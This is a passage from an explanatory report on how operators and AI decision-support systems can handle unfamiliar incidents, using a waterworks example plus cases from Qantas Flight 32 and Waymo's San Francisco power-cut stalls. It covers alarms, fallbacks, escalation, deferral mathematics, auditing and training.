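A water balance does not measure what is dissolved in the water, so it would not detect the retardant. The operators need a second measurement that works on a different principle and comes from outside the data that the AI system uses. Another optical meter would be wrong in the same way as the first. A conductivity meter, which responds to dissolved salts, might show a jump if the retardant contains them, and a laboratory sample could reveal that the treatment was failing. The operators should take the second measurement before they cut the dose, because it may show that the AI system's explanation is wrong.

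### Living with false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar incidents are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary cases. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are unfamiliar and 99,900 are ordinary, so the detector raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Operators would investigate about 55 false alarms for each true one, and could understandably stop taking alarms seriously.

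Those assumptions are optimistic. At the same false-alarm rate, the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images on average. Forty true alarms would make up only 0.8% of all alarms.

Combining two signals can help a lot if their false alarms have different causes. The table assumes that each signal has the 90% and 5% rates above, and that the two signals detect real incidents independently.

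| When the alarm sounds | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both signals, with unrelated false alarms | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Both signals, with half of the false alarms shared | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1% |
| Either signal, with unrelated false alarms | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |

When an alarm requires both signals, almost a quarter of the alarms are real, but 19 incidents are missed instead of ten. Most of this benefit disappears if the signals share half of their false alarms. Two scores from the same model will probably share many false alarms, so it makes more sense to pair a distance score with a water balance or an operator's report that something is odd.

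Responding in stages makes even the weak signal useful. Investigating all 5,085 alarms for 30 minutes each would take about 2,540 hours. A two-minute check of each alarm, such as comparing a second meter, would take 170 hours. If that check kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 331 would remain, and investigating those for 30 minutes each would take another 165 hours. Only alarms that pass both stages would justify the more demanding measures for incidents that nobody understands.

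The more harm the first response to an alarm can prevent, the more time and disruption it can justify. If 1.8% of alarms are real, it takes about 56 checks to find one real incident, so checking each alarm is worthwhile if catching that incident prevents enough harm to justify all 56 checks. At a waterworks, a two-minute look easily meets that standard, but shutting down the plant at every alarm would not.

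### When there are too many problems at once

An overly complicated incident may not set off any of these alarms. In the winter storm, the tripped pump, the filter out for cleaning and the late readings were all familiar, and each reading could have looked normal for the fault behind it. A distance score might detect the unusual combination, but it would not show whether the operators could still work out what to do. The operators can judge that by watching three things, without having to diagnose the incident.

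Unresolved faults are the easiest sign to count. A waterworks can set the alarm level from its own logs. If three or more faults were open at once on 12 days in eleven years, an alarm at three would sound about once a year, which is rare enough not to bother operators. But the count can be too low, because people tend to blame every symptom on the first fault they find. Klein and colleagues warn that a second, more damaging fault can go unnoticed this way. After finding a fault, operators should list the symptoms it does not explain. For example, a tripped pump explains a fall in flow but not a rise in chlorine.

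Conflicting procedures are a clearer sign of an unfamiliar incident. In the storm, the procedure for a tripped pump is to restart it, while the procedure for an overloaded filter is to reduce the flow. Each is right for its own fault. Software can detect the conflict without diagnosing the incident if someone has recorded in advance whether each procedure raises or lowers the flow, the pressure and the dose.

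The time remaining is most useful when expressed as the number of actions operators can still try. Suppose a change in pump speed takes six minutes to affect the reservoir and the readings arrive four minutes late, so operators see the result of an action after ten minutes. With twenty minutes of water left, they can see the results of two actions at most, and the second result arrives as the reservoir runs dry. Operators who plan to try one thing and then another therefore have only one attempt in practice, so the alarm should sound while there is still time for two.

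## What to do when neither can be relied on

An alarm can warn operators that they and the AI system may both be wrong, but they still have to choose what to do. There are five kinds of response, and it makes sense to consider them in this order:

1. Stabilise the situation and buy time.
2. Take a fallback, a tolerably safe action chosen in advance.
3. Make an observation that would tell the possible explanations apart.
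4. Escalate, which means passing the case to a further person, team or system with different knowledge.
5. Act on the best guess, in steps that the operators can undo.

The responses near the top need the least understanding of the incident. An operator can stop changing the dose without knowing why the water has cleared, but needs an explanation to make a good guess. Operators can also combine responses, for instance by keeping the river intake closed while they telephone a chemist.

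### Choosing a response

Gaining time means stopping whatever is making the situation worse. Mussi and colleagues define a "last time to decide", which can be used to calculate how much time an action gains. In the winter storm, the reservoir will last twenty minutes and a change in pump speed takes six minutes to affect it, so the operators have fourteen minutes to decide. If refusing the neighbouring town's request makes the water last thirty minutes, they have twenty-four. Waiting is a poor choice when the present state is already harmful. With the retardant in the river, badly treated water flows to the town while the operators think.

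When the waterworks' operators doubt the river water, their fallback is to close the intake and supply the town from the reservoir. This works against retardant, algae or anything else in the river, so they don't need a diagnosis first. But it doesn't work when the reservoir is nearly empty, and the decision to close has a deadline, which operators should write down before they become absorbed in the diagnosis. Either operator on shift should also have permission in advance to close the intake without asking a manager. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* mentions similar efforts in hospitals to let any member of a surgical team halt an operation.

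An observation is worth making only if different results would lead to different actions. For example, a conductivity reading is worth taking if a jump in it would make the operators close the intake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI systems, under which they should ask a clarifying question only if they expect the information gained to outweigh the burden of the interruption. The result must also arrive in time, so a laboratory culture that takes a day can't help with a decision due in an hour.

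Escalation helps if someone within reach knows more about the problem and can answer in time. Dietterich notes that in highly reliable organisations, such as flight deck crews on aircraft carriers, authority moves in a crisis to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank. In power grids, according to Mussi and colleagues, the lead operator is determined by rules set in advance, for example by region or by escalation to management. This prevents arguments about who is in charge, but the person in charge may know less than the operators do. A waterworks, for example, should therefore keep a separate list of who knows what, with telephone numbers.

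Acting on a guess comes last because it depends most on being right. The operators can limit the damage by changing the dose slightly, waiting for the result and changing it back if the water gets worse. This works only if the effect shows up before much harm is done and they can undo the step, and they cannot recall water that has already reached people's taps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that help is most useful before a commitment and may become less useful as side effects accumulate, so the operators should telephone the chemist before the first irreversible step.

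### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on an Airbus A380 that had left Singapore four minutes earlier with 469 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the debris damaged about 650 wires, and warning messages filled the cockpit display. The aircraft's monitoring system detects faults and shows the pilots the procedure for each one. The pilots had more advice than they could take in and no assurance that it suited the damage. People using AI decision support can face a similar problem, although this monitoring system does not learn from data as an AI system would.

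According to the Australian investigators' final report, ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the captain immediately set the autopilot to maintain altitude and heading. The crew then considered returning at once, climbing or holding. They decided to hold because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, and they requested about 30 minutes from air traffic control and a holding area within 56 km of the airport. The procedures took about 50 minutes, and the crew frequently reviewed the decision to hold and the remaining fuel.

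Meanwhile, the second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing, an observation that did not depend on the damaged wiring. When more messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew chose not to transfer any more fuel, because they were unsure whether the system was intact.

The crew then worked out which systems still functioned and what the aircraft could do with them. The number of faults made it hard to calculate the landing distance, but they eventually found that the runway was long enough. Before leaving the holding area they tested how the aircraft handled, and they did so again each time they changed its configuration for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, an hour and three quarters after the engine burst.

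The crew were just as cautious on the ground. Fuel was leaking, the brakes were very hot, and one engine would not shut down. Once firefighters had controlled the fire risk, the crew had the passengers leave by stairs on the other side of the aircraft and kept cabin crew at the remaining doors, ready to release the escape slides. No injuries were reported among the people on board.

One success does not prove that holding was the best choice. The debris had started a flash fire inside a wing tank. The fire went out by itself, but if it had kept burning, 50 minutes in the air could have been disastrous. The flight also happened to have five pilots in the cockpit, including two check captains, so the crew could easily spare one to inspect the wing. It would be harder for a waterworks with two operators on shift to send one to the river.

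### The mathematics of deferral

Researchers have studied a simpler form of this choice, in which a model either answers a case or hands it to a person. Early methods let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains the model to improve the combined decisions of the model and the person.

As before, let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the AI is wrong on case *x*, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the person is. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *f* the cost of the person's time. The model should hand over the case when

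*L* × *a*(*x*) > *L* × *h*(*x*) + *f*.

A model that follows this rule doesn't automatically hand over the cases it is least sure of, because the person may be even more likely to get them wrong. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that a person can outperform an ideal model only if they have information the model lacks. An operator has such information if they can hear the pump, but not if they see only the meters that the model reads.

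Suppose an error costs 100, the person's time costs 2, and an unfamiliar case gives the AI a 60% chance of error and the person a 50% chance. The expected costs are 60 and 52, so the rule hands the case to the person. It has correctly picked the better of two bad options. The repair is to add an option with its own expected cost *k*, such as a fallback:

expected cost = the smallest of *L* × *a*(*x*), *L* × *h*(*x*) + *f*, and *k*.

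If *k* is 15, the system uses the fallback in this case. It would use the AI's answer only if the AI's chance of error were below 15%, and the person's only if theirs were below 13%. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats declining to answer as deferral to a single expert with a fixed penalty, so a designer can add the fallback to the list of experts as another expert with a fixed penalty.

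In *A2C*, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that explicitly considered cases where neither the person nor the AI could decide reliably. They simulated such cases with records of network intrusions. A classifier working alone scored 33.4%, and deferring to a simulated expert raised this only to 35.2%. The data contained 5,012 records of kinds that the expert could know but the classifier did not, and 107,474 of kinds that neither knew. Letting the expert and an AI assistant investigate together raised the score to as much as 96.2%, but the researchers set the success rate of these investigations themselves, at between 50% and 100%. The simulation therefore shows how little deferral to an expert can achieve with this mix of cases, but not how well joint investigation would work.

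Newer methods choose both which expert to consult and what information to buy for that expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the combination with the lowest expected loss from errors plus fees. Information that corrects one expert's mistake may add little for another, so a laboratory sample might be worth buying for a chemist but not for a pump engineer.

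They also give an invented example relevant to escalation. One expert fails on 20% of cases. A second fails on 10% of the cases the first gets right and 60% of those the first gets wrong, or 20% overall (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). An organisation going by the second expert's average would expect a 20% error rate on escalated cases, but if only the first expert's failures are escalated, the rate will be 60%.

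All these rules need estimates of *a*(*x*) and *h*(*x*), which come from past cases, and an unfamiliar incident has few or none. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deal with scarce data by using a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy. They group cases by the AI's confidence and have experts check the answers it hands over. If all *n* checked answers in a group were right, and the system expects to handle *T* cases, it treats the accuracy in that group as

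e^(−(ln *T* + ln ln *T*)/*n*).

With 10,000 cases, three correct answers count as an accuracy of 2%, 20 as 56%, and 500 as 98%. These cautious estimates are useful because the system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts, so it could not correct an estimate that was too high. But if the AI assigns very high confidence to its answer about the retardant, the case will fall into a group with hundreds of correct answers and so get a high estimate. A warning from outside the model, such as a failed water balance, should therefore be able to override the calculation.

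### A decision with costs

The waterworks can use the same arithmetic without training a model. Suppose the river has cleared for no obvious reason, and a wrong decision would do 100 units of damage, counting both money and harm. All the figures below are invented.

| Option | Cost of the option itself | Chance of error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess now | 0 | 40% | 40 |
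| Close the intake (fallback) | 10 | 5% | 15 |
| Escalate, including the delay | 13 | 15% | 28 |

The fallback is clearly best here, but closing the intake does little harm when the reservoir is full and much more when firefighters need the water. If closing it causes a loss of *F*, the fallback's expected loss is *F* + 5, so escalation is better once *F* exceeds 23.

The operators can't know that the chance of error is 40%, but they only need to judge whether it is below 15%. With the fallback at 15, acting at once is better only below that threshold, so operators who are less than 85% confident in the guess should close the intake. If the fallback is unavailable, acting at once is better than escalating only when the chance of error is below 28%.

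A quick test may be better still. Suppose a conductivity test costs 3, detects 90% of the cases where the guess is wrong, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it is right. The operators would get a warning 42% of the time and close the intake, at a cost of 15. They would get no warning 58% of the time and act on their guess, with a 6.9% chance of error. The expected cost is

3 + 0.42 × 15 + 0.58 × 6.9 = 13.3,

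slightly less than the 15 for closing the intake straight away. If the test cost more than 4.7, it would not be worth doing.

The 15% for escalation is the figure most likely to be wrong. It has to be the specialist's error rate on cases like this one, not the average across all cases. Suppose the specialist is wrong 10% of the time when the operators' guess is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, as in the example from Montreuil and colleagues. The guess here has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the specialist would be wrong 30% of the time (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%). The expected loss from escalating would then be 43, which is worse than acting on the guess. The specialist is still more accurate than the operators, but not by enough to make up for the delay.

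The calculation also assumes that the operators adopt the specialist's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that can correct an expert's answer. The operators can do the same, for instance by rejecting an answer that conflicts with a water sample the specialist has not seen.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. Here people advise and the AI decides, which is the reverse of decision support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the driving system can use or reject the staff's advice.

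Waymo (2026) confirmed in a filing to California's utilities regulator that staff had received more requests than they could answer promptly. The first traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

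Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the problem with traffic lights. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that the disruption delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

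Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also says that the confirmation requests dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts. That record was weak evidence of how they would work in a large power cut, because the number of cars requesting confirmation at the same time had never been so high.

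The cars' fallback also became less safe as more of them used it. It is sensible for one car to wait at a junction until someone replies, but many waiting cars block the road for everyone, including ambulances. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request as a separate problem.

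### When one event produces many cases

Escalation usually works because few requests for help arrive at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars. If each car independently needed help 1% of the time, about 30 would need it at any moment, and the number would almost never exceed 70. But if one event made 5% of the cars request help at once, those 70 people would have 150 requests to handle. The average number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many staff an emergency requires.

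The waterworks could have the same problem if several towns along the river called the same chemist. Suppose the fallback costs 30, so its expected cost is 35, and each case already in the queue adds 5 to the cost of escalation.

| Cases already waiting | Expected cost of escalation | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | Escalate |
| 1 | 33 | Escalate |
| 2 | 38 | Fallback |
| 3 | 43 | Fallback |

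With three cases ahead in the queue, escalation is worse even than acting on the guess, at 40. Escalation also does more harm than this comparison shows, because each new case delays those behind it. Saketos and colleagues derive a rule that accounts for this delay by comparing the risk of an error with the backlog, and it stops handing over cases when the queue is full. But their model assumes that cases arrive independently and that the experts are always right, and neither assumption is safe when an unfamiliar event causes all the cases.

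A backlog can also lead reviewers to check fewer of the AI's answers. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), this happens because a longer queue makes their time more valuable. Wrong advice would then be more likely to get through when it is most common.

A backup channel does not help if the same event overloads it too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times during the power cut and once waited 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but a network failure could also prevent people who need help from reaching those who could give it.

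A better approach is to escalate the event once instead of each case. Waymo says it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can respond sooner. But a mistake in a shared decision affects every case at once. At the waterworks, the chemist could advise all the towns on the river in one call, but each should still test its own water before following the advice.

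An organisation can also reduce the number of such cases in advance. When a storm approached the San Francisco area in November 2026, Waymo followed the forecast and took some cars off the road before pausing the service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

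It is easy to estimate in advance how many cases can be escalated. If the chemist needs 15 minutes for each case and every town must decide within 40 minutes, the chemist can help two towns. Any other towns need a fallback that they have practised and can carry out without a phone call.

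## How to learn from an incident and train for the next

Suppose the fire retardant has passed the intake, and the waterworks wants to know why it sent badly treated water to the town. The plant log shows the meter readings and the dose, but not whether the operators already believed the river had settled or came to believe it because the AI system recommended a smaller dose.

### What to record

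Asking the operators the next day helps less than one would hope. As Silvagni, Spada and colleagues point out in *Sim-SEA* (2026), incident reports rely on reconstructed accounts, which hindsight and faulty memory can distort. An operator who now knows about the spill may sincerely remember having had doubts. It is better to record the case as it unfolds. Measuring joint error already requires the operator's judgement before the advice, the AI system's output, the final decision and the true outcome. To learn from an incident, the works also needs:

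- the AI system's confidence and the model version
- what the operators and the AI system could each observe, including late readings, noises from the plant and telephone calls
- the effect the operators expected from their decision
- how and when somebody established the outcome

Knowing what the operators and the AI system could each observe helps the waterworks choose a remedy. If a conductivity meter registered a jump but its reading reached neither the AI system nor the operators' screen, someone should connect the meter. If the reading was on the screen and nobody looked, the waterworks needs a better display or different training. If the waterworks has no such meter, training alone would not have supplied the missing evidence.

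Operators who receive several thousand recommendations a year will not write down a judgement before each one. A program could prompt them to do so in one in 20 cases, chosen at random, and in every case that sets off an alarm. It has to select the cases before anyone knows the outcome, or the records will cover only the cases that already looked interesting.

Near misses belong in the same records. Dietterich defines a near miss as a case that would have ended far worse if the situation or an earlier action had been slightly different. The works could replay the winter storm in its simulator with a little less water in the reservoir and see whether the town would have run out of water.

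### Auditing the cases where everyone agreed

People usually open an incident report because something visibly went wrong or two opinions differed. When an operator follows wrong advice, there is no disagreement, and the harm may appear weeks later and look unrelated. If some residents have stomach trouble after a week of under-treated water, most will probably blame something they ate.

Suppose the waterworks gets 5,000 recommendations a year, and its operators follow 4,600 and reject 400. Reviewing the 400 rejections can't reveal any case where the operators followed wrong advice. If the waterworks instead audits a random sample of 300 of the 4,600, and laboratory results show that six were wrong, it can estimate that the operators followed wrong advice about 92 times that year (6/300 × 4,600). The true number could be anywhere from about 34 to 200, but without the audit the waterworks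 might have counted none.

It makes sense to look harder at conditions where both the data and the staff's experience are thin, as long as the analyst re-weights the results. Suppose 40 of the 4,600 cases fall under such conditions. The works reviews all 40 and finds ten errors, then reviews a random 260 of the other 4,560 and finds three. The estimate is

10 + 3 × 4,560/260 = 63.

Without re-weighting, 13 errors in 300 cases would scale up to 199.

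An audit that concentrates on disagreements can include few cases of agreement. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested systems that match patients to clinical trials. Two systems both matched the reference answer on 82.1% of patient–trial pairs, but the audit drew its 32 pairs evenly from four patterns of agreement, so only eight came from that group. The paper states that this design does not estimate an overall rate. Even if the audit had found no errors in those eight, the error rate in the whole group could have been as high as 31%.

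The auditor also has to be independent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a second model re-checked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them. According to the paper, up to about 7% could still be in dispute, and a second model's agreement doesn't verify the decisions because models can share errors.

Cases where the AI system raised no warning and the operators did nothing also count as agreement, and they are easy to forget. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a pilot audit to decide which records to audit next. In 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled, the pilot found 62 misses and eight false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the second round of auditing targeted the records that the model had not flagged.

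Auditors miss errors too. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the notes with errors. One can measure how many errors auditors miss by planting known errors (seeded errors) among verified cases. If the waterworks' auditors find 15 of 20 seeded errors, they probably find about three quarters of the real ones, and the estimate of 92 should rise to about 123. The correction works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

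### Updating the model from a handful of cases

After the audit, the waterworks may have one record of the retardant and three of the valve that sticks in frost. Developers can give these cases extra weight in training, simulate variants of them, let the system look them up, or write explicit rules. Each method can make the AI system worse on ordinary cases, which make up nearly all of its work.

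For any of them, the developers should run the old and new versions on the same ordinary cases and count the answers that changed. If the old version is right on 1,900 of 2,000 cases and the new one on 1,905, the update may have fixed 45 answers and broken 40 that the operators don't yet know to double-check. Small increases in false alarms also matter. With 5,000 recommendations a year, an increase of half a percentage point adds 25 false alarms a year, all to catch a valve that sticks about once in four years.

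Extra weight is the simplest method. If each valve record counts 1,000 times in a data set of 40,000, the three records make up about 7% of the total weight. Training then pushes the model towards anything the three have in common. That might be the stuck valve, or it might be that all three incidents happened on January nights, in which case the model will raise false alarms on ordinary January nights. Developers should check those nights separately. They should also train on two of the valve records, test on the third, and repeat until they have left out each record once. As with the rare tumours, the model may otherwise recognise only the records it trained on. (Adjusting an existing model on the new cases alone is riskier still, because it can overwrite what the model learned before. The usual protection is to mix in a large sample of old cases.)

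A simulator can turn one incident into hundreds of variants, with the valve sticking at different temperatures, flows and times of day. This breaks up accidental patterns like the January nights but can introduce a new one. If simulated meters are less noisy than real ones, the model may learn that smooth readings mean a stuck valve, and raise the alarm whenever real readings are smooth. Simulating many ordinary days as well removes that false cue. The final test should use only real records, including a valve incident that the developers did not use to build the variants.

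Retrieval makes use of past incidents without changing the model. A program searches a store of incidents and shows the closest ones to the operators, or adds them to the text that a language model reads before it answers. Even a single case is useful immediately, and staff can delete it if it is wrong. However, the program may retrieve incidents that are only superficially similar. After a well-documented algal bloom, every report of greenish water may bring up that incident, and both the operators and the model may start to mistake other problems for blooms. Developers can run ordinary cases with and without the store to count how many answers get worse. They also need to know how often the program retrieves an incident when nothing in the store is relevant.

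An explicit rule can also be written from a single case. After the retardant incident, the works could add the rule "If the river clears within two days of heavy rain, do not recommend a lower dose until a second kind of measurement agrees." The rule doesn't mention retardants, so it might also catch a kind of spill that nobody has thought of. Before switching it on, the works can replay eleven years of logs to count the days on which it would have applied. A rule that applied on 12 days would add almost no work, but operators would soon click past one that applied on 400. Rules also accumulate, so the software that looks for conflicting procedures should check them too.

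The waterworks could reasonably start by writing a rule within days, then add the incident to the store once someone has confirmed the cause, and retrain only when there are enough cases to keep some for testing. Rules and stored cases are easy to withdraw, while the side effects of retraining are harder to find.

### Training people for incidents they have not seen

Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for a study published in 2013. According to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. They knew the correct responses, so they probably had trouble recognising when to use them. Casner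 advised varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise.

A later simulator experiment in the Netherlands tested that advice on 20 airline pilots, divided mostly at random into two groups of ten. Each group flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in total, in which an engine or the rudder failed. The predictable group knew beforehand what would fail and mostly repeated the same runs. The varied group knew only that something would fail, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair. The order of their failures was mixed, and the timing, wind and affected side varied.

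In the main test, one engine slowly lost power and the rudder then lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing under these conditions, so the pilots had to work out how to do it. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight.

The pilots also faced a speed indicator that drifted from the true speed, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The two groups showed no clear difference on this fault. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, not how to handle surprises in general. The groups were small, and the tests came straight after the practice, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Still, the result suggests that varied drills prepare people for new versions of a problem they know,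 but may do little for something like the retardant incident.

Making mistakes during training can also help. *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of teaching emergency medicine residents to read head scans. All the residents saw the same nine teaching cases and the same explanations. Two groups answered questions about each scan before seeing the explanation, and the researchers made one group's questions hard enough to cause many errors.

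| Training | Errors while learning | Score on familiar cases | Score on novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, then explanation | 51.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Easy questions, then explanation | 15.8% | 73.6% | 45.2% |
| Explanation only | – | 74.4% | 40.9% |

A test with only familiar cases would have found no difference between the methods. Only 150 of the 212 residents finished, and more dropped out of the group with hard questions than out of the group with explanations only. If the weaker residents were the ones who left, the measured gap is larger than the true effect. But the remaining residents in each group did equally well on familiar cases, so dropout is less likely to explain the whole difference.

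The waterworks could therefore let operators commit to a diagnosis in each drill before anyone explains what went wrong, and vary the season, the failed meter and the time of day between drills. *Ensuring Knowledge Transfer*, a small study of students working with simulated patients, suggests that variety may not be enough without feedback and structured reflection. After a bloom drill, the trainer might ask the operators what they would have done if the reservoir had been empty. Some drills should also combine faults. Flying's *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?* criticises airlines for usually training pilots on one emergency at a time, although real emergencies often involve several failures at once.

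Real incidents are a good source of drills. Silvagni and colleagues turned ten reported events into simulations in the actual treatment room of an Italian children's emergency department. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the team then discussed it for 45. The 59 participants rated their own skills higher afterwards, but this is weak evidence because there was no control group and people are poor judges of their own competence. The practical changes are more convincing. The department rearranged the workspace, introduced a medication aid and wrote a procedure for assigning roles.

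### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge's argument about lost practice also applies to people who work with AI every day. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine use of AI. In that study, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised and compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

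Randomised experiments on other tasks support the same conclusion. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. AI help improved their results at first, but their performance fell sharply once the researchers removed the help. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but 17% lower in an exam without the tutor. A tutor with more structured guidance reduced this loss. These participants were learners, and experienced operators may lose less.

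A manager who sees only assisted results may not notice any of this. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. The waterworks should therefore test its operators without AI advice, on cases they have not seen.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show why a better AI checker can leave an organisation less able to catch errors when the checker fails. In their simulated organisations, staff work with the checker, and practice costs money. With the least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, it detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails,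 because practice no longer seemed worth paying for. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, not from real workplaces.

Retraining after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. In an example from the same paper, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay at the required level until then, they must start about 37% above it (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

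Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for AI-assisted work, under which people would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take periodic tests without it, and return under supervision if they fall below the minimum. They would base that minimum on how many errors people must be able to detect, because people can work the required hours and still lose the skill.

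On one shift in ten, the waterworks could hide the AI system's recommendations unless the operators were about to do something the system rated as dangerous. This would give the operators practice and produce a record of their judgement before they see any advice.

### Keeping their knowledge different

Training the operators and updating the AI system from the same incident report is easiest, but if the report is wrong, both will make the same mistake. Gan and Gan warn that a similar problem can arise when a human reviewer and a second model rely on the same incorrect reference material.

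Suppose an investigation has a 10% chance of naming the wrong cause. If the operators and the AI system both learn from that one report, there is a 10% chance that both will misjudge the next such incident. If each learns from a different investigation, and the two investigations' errors are independent, that chance falls to 1%. There is also an 18% chance that exactly one of them will be wrong, in which case they would disagree. Two investigations of one event will rarely be fully independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

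When operators and AI assistants learn from each other, the effect can be the same as when both learn from one report. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, propose that AI assistants should learn from operators' actions and feedback while supporting the operators' own learning. This spreads useful knowledge quickly, but it also copies the operators' mistakes into the model, as wrong labels do.

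The waterworks can deliberately keep some of the difference between how the operators and the model learn from an incident. The developers can train the model on the raw readings and wait for physical evidence, such as an inspection of the valve, before they label the cause. The operators can visit the river, talk to the fitter and hear several possible explanations. The works can also leave one instrument out of the model's inputs, so that the operators have evidence the model has not used, although the model might give worse advice without it. Withholding safety information would be a bad way to create variety, and everyone should know when to close the intake. The test for joint errors, repeated after each update, should use cases that neither the operators nor the model has seen.

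### Pooling incidents across organisations

A waterworks that sees an algal bloom once every eleven years will learn slowly, but 200 works with the same rate would collect about 18 blooms a year if they shared their records. Sharing would also make audits more precise. If one works checks 60 cases where the human and the AI agreed and finds no errors, it can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 5%. If 50 similar works did the same and pooled their results, their 3,000 cases would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

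NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary reports for decades. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* used such reports and airline records to build simulator scenarios around disturbances that crews had handled well. A trainer can use a pool of reports like this even if each event appears in it only once.

Counting events in the pool is harder. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, found 4,361 reports that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many flights went unreported. A crew that never noticed its mistake would not have reported being surprised. Joint errors can go unnoticed in the same way, so a pool of incident reports from works that do not audit cases where the human and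 the AI agreed will contain few of them.

Differences between sites also limit the use of pooled incident records. One water treatment plant may log a bloom as "algae" and another as "filter blockage", and a dose that worked in a cold, slow river may fail in a warm one. Records therefore need to include the type of plant, the instruments and the model version. These details can make a small plant easy to identify, so its operators may prefer not to report.

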